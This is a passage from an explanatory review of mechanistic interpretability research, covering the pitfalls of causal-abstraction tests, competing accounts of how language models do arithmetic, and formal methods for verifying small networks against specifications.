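3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead to it.
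4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, with at least one to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The paper treats these conditions as reasonable for modern networks, though not guaranteed. For example, it shows that a randomly initialized transformer almost certainly meets the second condition if it calculates with unlimited precision.

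The proof relies on the fact that such a map can work like a lookup table. The three-neuron network from the first section outputs yes when the smaller of x and y is at least 3. Its activations are different for every pair, so we can build a map with one coordinate for "x is at least 3" and use the remaining coordinates to record the pair. Suppose we copy the first coordinate from (5,0) into (1,4). The result combines "x is at least 3" with "the pair is (1,4)". No real input produces that combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. We choose activations that make the network output yes, as a network with separate detectors would. Repeating this for every combination gives an IIA of 100%, even though the network only uses the smaller number and the conjuncts come from the map.

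Such a map would require complete knowledge of the network and its inputs, and Sutter and colleagues call it an extreme form of overfitting. They therefore trained small invertible neural networks as maps to test whether training finds similar ones in practice. On hierarchical equality, these maps scored almost perfectly for both equalities in all three layers, so the results no longer showed that only the first layer holds them. The maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

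The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. A sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet the maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialized models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover those random models, because they can't solve the task. The maps reached that score by learning to solve the task themselves.

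*Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers making causal claims must disclose the assumptions behind them. For causal abstraction, one such assumption is that the correspondence between network and algorithm is real and survives intervention. The paper discusses this assumption in connection with the Alpaca experiment. The assumption matters because, by the theorem, a perfect score from an unrestricted map is no evidence that the network mirrors the algorithm.

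### Simpler maps and unfamiliar inputs

One reply is that the map needed to reach a high score becomes simpler as a network learns. Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which began to master the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer invertible network, used as the map, scored almost perfectly throughout training, even when the model's weights were still random. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later. Linear maps came close only by the end, and their scores rose roughly alongside the model's accuracy.

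This is evidence that training makes the relevant variable easier to reach, and a reason to always compare a trained network with an untrained one. It leaves open how simple a map must be before a match counts as real. Researchers faced the same question with probes, small models trained to read information out of activations, and never agreed on an answer. Sutter and colleagues find the result for linear maps suggestive but admit they can't formally justify the intuition. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task too.

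Unfamiliar inputs provide a stricter test. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The map had fitted the training names instead of capturing a general variable for their order.

The price experiment does much better by this standard, since its alignments carried over to a new price range, new surrounding text and new answer words. Wu and colleagues ran the same search on a randomly initialized model of Alpaca's design and reached up to 69% IIA, about the same as always giving the most common answer. That score fell to 0% in every test under new conditions. They also found directions that made the random model favor the words "dog" and "give". Transfer to new conditions therefore supports mirroring much better than a high score on familiar ones does, although it doesn't rule out a second algorithm that transfers equally well.

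### Linear maps can also mislead

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This blocks the trick with the equality circuit, because whether two values are equal isn't a weighted sum of them. It also prevents the map from working as a lookup table. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information in ways that linear maps can't isolate, so a test limited to these maps could miss it.

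It doesn't remove the problem completely, either. Several of the same researchers describe a remaining weakness in Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*. It arises when a network has two unrelated directions:

- One separates the inputs by some property, but the network doesn't use it for the task in question.
- The other changes the output when someone moves the activations along it.

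A linear map can join two directions into a single variable. Suppose the first direction has a value of −1 for sentences about a man and 1 for sentences about a woman, and has no effect on the verb. The second controls the verb, which is plural when the value is above 0, but the value is −0.5 for every sentence in our set. If we treat the diagonal between the two directions as a single variable and copy its value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the values along both directions rise by 1. The second becomes 0.5, so the model writes "are" instead of "is". The swap makes it look as if the model chooses the verb by gender, which it never does.

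Sutter and colleagues proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough along the first direction. They proved a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions. They also found such maps in real language models, including one that linked the subject's gender to the verb's grammatical number in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model.

Sutter and colleagues' more worrying example involved a plausible algorithm. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it uses a variable for whether the units column carries. If it does, copying in "no carry" from 18 + 11 while the model computes 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable. They allowed slightly more freedom, a rotation followed by any reversible linear map on just two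 coordinates, and the swaps then worked well.

But three results suggest that Llama doesn't use what they found:

- Removing both coordinates lowered accuracy only to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%.
- One direction in the plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. For a variable that a model really uses, the two should line up, as they did when the researchers tested ordinary agreement between subject and verb.
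- The same kind of map could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

The small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive by itself, since language models can sometimes compensate for missing components, but the results together are convincing. These swaps revealed no carry variable that Llama relies on, though it may still have one.

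The price experiment used only rotations, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. A map could in principle combine a direction that only records whether the price exceeds the lower bound with another that pushes Alpaca toward answering yes. Because no price fails both checks, swaps using that combination would give the right answers. Removing the matched coordinates would be a useful further test. If Alpaca could still compare prices with the lower bound, it probably wouldn't be relying on those coordinates.

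Restricting the maps is therefore necessary but not sufficient to support a claim of mirroring. The claim is much stronger if the alignment also holds on new inputs and if removing the matched part impairs the network's computation of the corresponding conjunct but not the other.

### Replies that change the question

Some researchers respond that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this position seriously and compare it to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This standard is sensible for someone who only wants to steer a model. But meeting it doesn't show that the network mirrors the structure of the specification, because a description with two conjuncts and one with two cases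 would be equally acceptable. An engineer who planned to check the parts one at a time would still not know whether those parts exist.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work the same way without describing how either one works. They make variants of each network by altering components that play no role in the task, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If a network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, the two probably use different methods, and the score is 0. If there is no consistent difference, the score is 1.

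Sun and Toneva checked the method by compiling six RASP programs into transformers. Each program determines whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to detect duplicates. They trained 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks that shared a program scored high, pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. On the task of naming the recipient, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

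A high score by itself shows only that two networks are alike, and they could be alike without following the specification's structure. The method could support a claim that a trained network mirrors the rule if the other network were known to mirror it. An engineer could compile the specification into a transformer, make variants of it, and compare them with the trained network. A high score would then support the claim, but a low one would be harder to interpret, since even programs that all sort the list scored well below 1 with each other.

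Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, propose looking at what a network learns quickly next. They trained 100 small networks to compute 2x + 2, which has two natural algorithms. One doubles x and then adds 2, and the other adds 1 and then doubles. The algorithms agree on every input, but they differ in how easily they can be modified:

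| New task | Double, then add 2 | Add 1, then double |
|---|---|---|
| 4x + 2 | one change: multiply by 4 | two changes: add 0.5, then multiply by 4 |
| 4x + 4 | two changes: multiply by 4, then add 4 | one change: multiply by 4 |

The researchers retrained each network on six such pairs of tasks and assigned it an algorithm if it learned the predicted task faster in at least five of them. They assigned "double, then add 2" to 13 networks and "add 1, then double" to 54, leaving 33 unassigned. Random guessing would have assigned an algorithm to about 22 of the 100. Searching for parts did not help, because both x + 1 and 2x could be read perfectly from every layer of the networks.

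The same idea could help test whether a network represents conjuncts separately. Suppose a network has learned "x is at least 3 and y is at least 3", and we retrain it with a limit of 4 for x only. A network with a separate detector for each number needs one change, while a network that computes the smaller of x and y needs a new mechanism. If we raise both limits to 4, the first network needs two changes and the second needs one. A network that learns the change to x alone faster than the change to both limits would be more likely to have separate conjuncts.

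That would still be indirect evidence, because learning speed can depend on many other things. Morrison and colleagues discuss a hand-built network for which learning speed and a search for parts point to different algorithms. They consider treating learning speed as the true test of which algorithm a network uses. Under that definition, a network could follow a rule's structure without having separate parts for its conjuncts. Such a network might be easy to update when the rule changes, but an engineer couldn't check it one conjunct at a time.

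## How large language models do arithmetic

The school method of addition, with its carries, appears many times in the training text of almost every language model. Small transformers trained only on addition learn something close to this method. Models trained on general text also add well, and researchers have proposed four accounts of how they do it, none of which includes an explicit carry.

### Neurons that respond to patterns

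Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", and every number, including the answer, was a single token. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons in the middle and later layers then produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of this behavior.

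One of these neurons, in layer 24, is strongly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. It raises the scores of the numbers in that range, so for 226 − 68 it supports the right answer, 158, along with about thirty wrong ones. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number or a result with a particular remainder. If a second neuron supported every number ending in 8, and a third supported every number from 140 to 165, only 158 would get support from all three, so it would have the highest total. Small networks that add modulo n also combine overlapping sets in this way.

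Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into pattern types and ran two ablations:

- They removed all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on problems that didn't fit.
- For each problem, they removed neurons whose patterns fit that problem. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons with other patterns. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero, and this was true at every stage of training they tested.

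They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of simple rules with no overall algorithm. The ablations are good evidence that the neurons matter and that the pattern labels predict where they matter. But the labels are loose, because a neuron needed only about 60% overlap with a pattern to count as matching it. The ablations also can't rule out a common organization among the neurons.

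### Numbers on circles and a line

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers on several circles at once, much as small networks do for modular addition, and also along a straight line. Each circle has a period, which is how far one must count to go around it once. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100.

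To add 36 and 59 with this code, we add the angles on each circle:

- With period 10, 36 is at 6/10 of a turn and 59 is at 9/10. The total is 15/10, which is the same point as 5/10, so the answer ends in 5.
- With period 100, 36/100 plus 59/100 gives 95/100 of a turn.

The period-100 circle isn't enough by itself because 95 and 96 are almost at the same point on it. They are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. The line is needed because 95 and 195 share a point on all four circles. This method doesn't need a carry because a total of more than one turn continues around the circle.

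To test whether the models use this code, Kantamneni and Tegmark reconstructed GPT-J's activations for the first number from nine values, one for the line and two for each circle. They inserted the reconstruction into a prompt with a different first number and measured how much it raised the score of the answer to the original problem. The reconstruction raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a reconstruction from powers of the number. Deleting the nine directions did about as much damage as deleting everything the model had stored about the number.

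In GPT-J, attention heads bring the codes for both numbers to the last position, layers 14–18 build the code for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe this as the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two codes, which is the step researchers dispute in small networks. There is therefore strong evidence that these models use circular codes, but weaker evidence that they add by rotating points.

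### An estimate and a last digit

Also in 2025, researchers used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), researchers make such a graph by training a second network to reproduce the model's computation using units that are rarely active and easier to interpret, then calculating how much each unit contributes to later ones.

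The graph for 36 + 59 had two paths:

1. One path estimated the size of the sum. It combined "about 36" with "about 60" and produced "about 92".
2. The other path handled the last digits exactly. It worked like a memorized table in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5.

Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92, so it is the answer. In general, the last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 are enough to determine the sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to the wrong answer, because 89 is closer to 85 than to 95.

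When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method: 6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. They propose that a model learns to add and to explain addition separately, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text. An attribution graph is an approximation and could miss a carry, but a model's description of the school method is still poor evidence that it used the method.

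The table of last digits is also active outside arithmetic problems. For example, it was active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering started after 1959, so the year of publication was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the units for "6 and 9" with those for "9 and 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

Finding such paths still takes expert work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested automatic labeling on about 200 addition prompts. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups of units got a name describing an arithmetic mechanism. Most names merely identified a digit or a plus sign.

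### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) give the account closest to the school method. They looked for neurons whose activations distinguish digit sums in one column, such as 7 + 1 and 7 + 2 in the units. They then ran interchange interventions on these neurons. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If we copy only the units neurons' activations from the second problem into the first, the answer should become 573.

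The model's answer changed in exactly the predicted way in this share of additions:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are far from 100%, and Baeumel and colleagues chose the neuron cutoff that worked best for each circuit. But the swaps rarely affected the wrong digit. All three models represent a three-digit number as one token, so the division into columns didn't come from tokenization.

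In Llama 3 8B, addition and subtraction use mostly different neurons. Among the 100 most distinctive neurons per layer, the overlap between the two operations was 19% for the units digit, 9% for the tens digit and 20% for the hundreds digit.

None of these problems involved carrying, so Baeumel and colleagues ran a separate test. They copied the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries, into 347 + 231. The answer should become 582 if the units circuit also sends a carry to the tens, and 572 if it doesn't. The swaps mainly raised the probability of answers like 572. The units circuit therefore seems to determine its own digit, while some other part of the model handles carries. In the school method, the units step produces both the digit and the carry.

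### Whether the accounts conflict

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models is still missing. But the four accounts overlap a good deal. Each includes something that determines the last digit and something that determines the size of the answer:

| Account | Last digit | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern neurons | Neurons for remainders and digit patterns | Neurons for ranges |
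| Circles and a line | Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | Circle with period 100, and the line |
| Two paths | Table of last digits | Estimate of the sum |
| Digit circuits | Units circuit | Tens and hundreds circuits |

The first two accounts can describe the same neurons. A wave with period 10 peaks at every tenth number, so a neuron that is active only near the peaks responds to numbers with a particular last digit. A neuron that follows a wave with a long period responds to a range of numbers. Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a shared mechanism is more likely than two separate ones. Baeumel and colleagues also found pattern neurons inside their digit circuits. A neuron that responds to even results was in the units circuit, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit. They looked at only a small sample of neurons, so this evidence is only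 suggestive.

The neuron counts are harder to reconcile. Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5% of the neurons in a layer, while about 60% belonged to a digit circuit in Llama 3 8B. Different selection methods probably explain much of this gap. Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the answer, but a neuron can distinguish 7 + 1 from 7 + 2 without affecting the answer much.

The carry test could reveal a conflict between two accounts of how models do arithmetic. If a model combines a last digit with an estimate, as Claude seems to, then changing the last digit of 578 to 2 while leaving the estimate near 578 should produce 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. If the model uses separate digit circuits, the same change should produce 572. For many other pairs of problems, the two accounts predict the same answer, so the published averages don't decide between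 them. The experiments also used different models. A simple way to compare the accounts would be to run the test only on pairs where their predictions differ.

How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects how it does arithmetic. A model that stores 578 as one token has to compute all three digits at once, while a model with a token for each digit writes the 5 first and can compute the others later. In Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens, Baeumel and colleagues found that when the model writes the first digit, it has a large circuit for the hundreds digit, a smaller one for the tens digit in a few layers, and none for the units digit. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models with single-digit tokens might not use the bag of heuristics they describe, since the methods people use also depend on separating the digits.

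### The same adder for months and weekdays

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest link between circles and neurons. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. It does not add on a circle of 12, as small networks do for modular addition, even though it represents the months on one.

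The evidence for this comes from swapping activations between the two kinds of question. When the relevant part of the activations was copied from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Two month questions that both had the answer March produced different numbers in the addition problem when one sum was 3 and the other was 15. The swaps sometimes produced 114 instead of 14, which fits the circular code because 14 and 114 share a point on every circle whose period divides 100.

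Just 28 neurons in layer 18 add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Here the neurons and the circles are parts of a single mechanism.

This mechanism is closer to the two-case specification of modular addition than anything researchers found in networks trained on that task. Llama 3.1 8B computes the ordinary sum first, as in the specification. Its later layers might then subtract 12 if the total is more than 12, or simply associate each total with a month. Many mistakes occur in this conversion from total to month. For month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swaps still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time.

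The model also reuses neurons when the same problem is written in a different format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. For problems that Llama 3 8B solved in one format but not in another, they copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. But the shared neurons are in the second half of the model, where the answer is already forming, so some of the copied activations may have contained the right answer.

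### Whether models represent the carry

Newer models provide more direct evidence about carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which has a token for each digit, as it added three ten-digit numbers. Probes on the model's last layer could read the last digit of a column's own total with 98.6% accuracy and the carry into that column with 96.8%.

The carry appears to be graded rather than a whole number. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential" for each column: take the totals of the columns to its right, divide the nearest by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and add up the results. The true carry is the whole part of this number. For the hundreds column, two familiar-looking sums give:

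- 555 + 448: 9/10 + 13/100 = 1.03, so the carry is 1.
- 555 + 444: 9/10 + 9/100 = 0.99, so the carry is 0.

The potentials are only 0.04 apart, so a model that estimates them with a little noise will sometimes get the carry wrong. Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors were concentrated where the potential was close to a whole number. The error rates were consistent with random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which would push a potential of 1.03 below 1 about 27% of the time.

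Like the school method, this mechanism has a column total and a carry, but the school method passes an exact carry from one column to the next. The evidence that the model uses the graded carry is incomplete. Wen and colleagues changed the output from 4 to 5 by moving activations from "digit 4, carry 1" toward "digit 5, carry 2". That direction includes the change of digit itself, so the result doesn't show that changing the carry alone would change the output.

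Researchers may be able to read a carry from a model that doesn't use it to add. In 36 + 59 = 95, the answer's last digit is smaller than the 6 in 36, which can happen only if the units column carries. Any model that stores the numbers and their sum therefore has information about the carry. Using swaps in Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found no carry variable that the model relies on.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found the same gap between reading a carry and using it to control the answer in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Probes read carries about equally well from an early version of the model, trained to imitate example answers, and from the final version, which also had reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. But when Dalton used trained swaps to reverse one carry, the complete answer changed as predicted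 in only 1 of 64 cases for the early version and 8 of 64 for the final one. Copying whole activations never produced the predicted change. Dalton notes that the swaps may have targeted the wrong places, so the model could still use a carry that these methods missed.

The same study suggests that carries matter more when the model writes them down before answering. Dalton showed each version of the model another version's written working and asked for the final answer. Every version was more accurate when it read the final version's working. Dalton also blocked attention to the lines that apply a carry, and this changed the final version's later predictions more than the early version's. Written working can therefore be part of the calculation, whereas Claude described carrying after it had answered.

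### Tasks other than arithmetic

The arithmetic findings generalize better to new wordings of a problem than to new operations. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same adder for sums and dates, but addition and subtraction share few of their most distinctive neurons. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four basic operations, about 45% of the important neurons were important only for that operation. The circles and line also captured less of what GPT-J uses to multiply by 1.5 or do whole-number division than of what it uses to add.

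*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a general addition circuit justifies trusting a model on unfamiliar additions, as long as the model keeps using that circuit. The paper describes language models as mixtures of mechanisms that can cooperate or compete, so a model may have a good circuit that doesn't determine its answer in a particular case.

In the paper's example from outside arithmetic, Claude 3.5 Haiku received the symptoms of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and had to suggest another symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances, and the attribution graph showed that it had first represented the likely diagnosis, preeclampsia. Suppressing that representation changed the suggestion to decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. The model therefore used an intermediate step that a doctor would recognize, but according to the paper,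 a trace like this is a reason to trust the model only in similar cases.

Written rules, such as a lender's criteria, are even less like addition. Models see many sums in training, but a particular rule may appear only in the prompt, as in the price question that Alpaca answered. The experiments on addition can't show whether a model would form a separate part for each condition of such a rule. They also don't show what the largest current models do, since Feucht, Naganna, Wen, Dalton and their colleagues all studied models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

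## What this means for checking a network against a written specification

### What an engineer would gain from mirroring

If a network mirrors its specification, an engineer can check it with far fewer tests. Suppose a rule has five conditions joined by "and", each about a different number, and each number can take six values. An engineer who can see only the network's answers has to test all 6⁵ = 7,776 possible inputs to be certain that the network follows the rule.

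If the network has a separate detector for each condition, the engineer can work in two stages:

- Test each of the five detectors on the six values of its own number. This takes 5 × 6 = 30 tests.
- Test the output for every combination of yes and no that the detectors can produce. This takes 2⁵ = 32 tests.

The total is 62 tests. With ten conditions, the engineer would need 1,084 tests instead of about 60 million. A rule with cases allows a similar reduction, because the engineer can check the part that identifies the case and then test each case's rule only on the inputs it covers.

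The 62 tests are enough only if each detector's reading depends only on its own number and nothing except the five readings affects the output. The tests don't establish either condition. Suppose a network has five perfect detectors, plus one neuron that reverses the answer for the single input (4, 1, 5, 0, 2). The tests cover at most 62 of the 7,776 inputs, so they will probably miss this one.

To prove the premise, the engineer has to work from the weights. This is easy if a detector's weights from the other four numbers are all exactly zero, but that is rare in trained networks. Otherwise, the engineer needs a limit on how much the other numbers can change the detector's reading. Suppose that with the other numbers switched off, a detector reads at least 0.9 when its condition holds and at most 0.1 when it doesn't. If the engineer can show from the weights that the other numbers shift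 the reading by no more than 0.3, it will always be at least 0.6 when the condition holds and at most 0.4 when it doesn't. A cutoff of 0.5 then gives the right result for all 7,776 inputs.

Ablations and swaps don't provide such a limit, because they show only what happened on the inputs that researchers tried.

### Three ways to check a network

An engineer with a precise specification could take any of three routes:

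1. **Check the network part by part.** The network must have a part for each conjunct or case, and the engineer must know where each part is and prove that nothing else interferes.
2. **Prove that the outputs are correct, using whatever structure the network has.** This requires an accurate account of the mechanism and a limit on how far the real network departs from it. The mechanism doesn't have to resemble the specification.
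3. **Extract a program and verify the program.** The engineer can then use ordinary methods for checking software, but must also show that the program and the network agree on every input. The 90% agreement that Huang and colleagues required of their extracted programs is not enough for this.

Only the part-by-part check requires mirroring. That check is a special case of the proof of correct outputs, where the network happens to have the same structure as the specification.

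### Proofs of accuracy for small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the proof approach on 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layers. The transformers had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

A specification for this task could have two conjuncts, "the output is one of the four numbers" and "none of the four is larger than the output". The networks produce their output without checking either one. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give a number one lower, and it copies what it attends to. For the input 12, 11, 9, 5, about 76% of the attention goes to the 12 and 22% to the 11, so 12 gets the highest score.

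Each proof combines a calculation with a general argument that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. The researchers run the calculation on one network's weights to get a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that network. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. A much shorter one uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. In the list 12, 11, 9, 5, if neither the 11 nor the 9 could cause an error on its own, a mixture of the two can't either. To certify this list, it is enough to check simpler lists that keep the largest number and the last one, such as 12, 11, 11, 5 and 12, 9, 9, 5. The number of lists to check then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. Even shorter proofs use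 more of the mechanism, such as the fact that the extra weight the head gives large numbers hardly depends on the last number in the list.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of the attention head | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

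Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they must allow for the worst case in anything they leave unexplained. For example, the head attends more to larger numbers because of a product of several matrices, in which a single pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became useless. The real errors largely cancel out, but nobody has a short explanation of why. The researchers suspect that the same problem will arise across the layers of larger networks.

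A 95% guarantee doesn't prove that the network meets its specification, since the remaining 5% could include the inputs that matter most. In principle, an engineer could complete the check by running the network on only the inputs that the proof doesn't cover, about 790,000 of the 16.8 million.

### How an unfamiliar mechanism can shorten a proof

A network's own structure can make a proof shorter even when the specification has no such structure. In the ideal form of the circular code for modular addition, for example, the score of a candidate answer c depends only on a + b − c. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with all three frequencies, the right answer scored 3 and every other answer scored −0.5. Any other pair gives the same scores, possibly in a different order, so this one calculation covers all 49 pairs.

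The remaining step is to show that each of the trained network's scores is within 1.7 of its ideal value. The right answer would then score at least 1.3 and every wrong answer at most 1.2, so the network would always be right. A proof that followed the written specification would have to treat sums below 7 separately from the rest, even though the network handles all sums the same way.

Wu and colleagues used this kind of argument for their networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. For each network, they built an idealized version that follows their account of shuffled vectors exactly. Because the idealized version is symmetric, a single run checks it for all 14,400 pairs of reorderings. They calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones, and certified every pair for which this distance was too small to change the answer.

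They tried this on 100 networks, all of which were in fact perfectly accurate:

- For 45 networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. For about half, it guaranteed nothing.
- The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every pair. The advantage should grow with the size of the group, because the time for the proof increases with the square of the number of members and the time for running every pair increases with the cube.
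- The older account based on cosets gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the account. In some, neurons that should have shared a direction didn't. The failed proofs therefore helped the researchers find networks they didn't yet understand.

Ablations had been a less strict test. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with a series of interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the account couldn't be right, the results still supported it. A tight proof is therefore much stronger evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention. A failed proof is weaker evidence against one, because its worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

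### Proving that the rest of the network doesn't matter

To check a network part by part, an engineer has to prove that nothing outside the identified parts affects the output. Software for verifying neural networks can already do something similar on a small scale. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used it to find circuits in image classifiers that provably behave like the whole network.

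The method joins a copy of the circuit to the full network, gives both the same image, and holds everything outside the circuit constant in the copy. The software then determines whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set tolerance for any image in a small region around the original. Sampling could not cover this region because it is continuous and contains infinitely many images.

The usual way of finding circuits tests them only on sampled images. Depending on the dataset, 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found this way stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the certified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second.

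A second kind of certificate comes closer to what the engineer needs. It guarantees that the circuit's output stays within the tolerance for any values of the rest of the network that some image in the region could produce. Among circuits found by setting the rest of the network to zero or to its average, only 33% to 63% met this standard.

Hadad and colleagues also show how ablating one component at a time can mislead. Suppose a network combines three components by "xor", one holding y and two holding x. The two copies of x cancel, so the output is always y. Removing either copy of x changes the output, so each looks necessary, but removing both changes nothing. An engineer who removed components one at a time would wrongly conclude that the output depends on x.

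These certificates compare a circuit with its network, not with a specification, and they cover only small regions around chosen images. The verification software also can't yet handle the largest models. Still, an engineer could use the same technique to prove that a detector for one condition is isolated from the rest of a small network.

### Networks that provably compute a formula

Hara and Watanabe (2026) used extraction in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, designing networks that software can translate into logical formulas. They trained the networks on examples from family trees and graphs (sets of points joined by arrows). The tasks included deciding whether a person has a father and whether one point can be reached from another.

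The translation works by calculating limits on the network's output. For example, one network's output always lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person without a father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. Since a negative output means "no", the network computes exactly "this person has a father" for family trees of any size. Other software then checks whether the extracted formula is equivalent to the specification.

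Across 14 tasks with ten attempts each, the method produced 96 networks that provably meet their specification. Of the other 44 attempts, the software found an error in 18 and was inconclusive in 26, so some of those 26 networks may be correct.

One of the verified networks decides whether a path of at most six arrows leads from one point to another. The researchers gave it two verified networks as components, one for paths of up to two arrows and one for paths of up to four. The network learned to join these two relations in the opposite order from the specification, but the proof of correctness still works.

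This is the strongest result of its kind, but it comes from networks designed for translation. The researchers also chose which earlier relations each network could use. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real computers round numbers. An engineer can check much less of an ordinary trained network against its specification.

### Small networks that resist explanation

Proofs have to cover the worst case, and Gross and colleagues suggest that asking what typically happens may be more practical. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes this approach, trying to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights without running the network on examples. ARC counts such an estimate as useful if it is at least as accurate as random testing for the same amount of computing, but sets a stricter standard for full understanding.

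ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights on which to test this approach. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

- **Lists of two numbers, 10 weights.** From the weights, the researchers deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of examples to do as well.
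- **Lists of three numbers, 32 weights.** The network is right 98.5% of the time, and ARC considers it more or less understood.
- **Lists of ten numbers, 432 weights.** The network is right 95.3% of the time. ARC put substantial effort into this network without fully explaining it.

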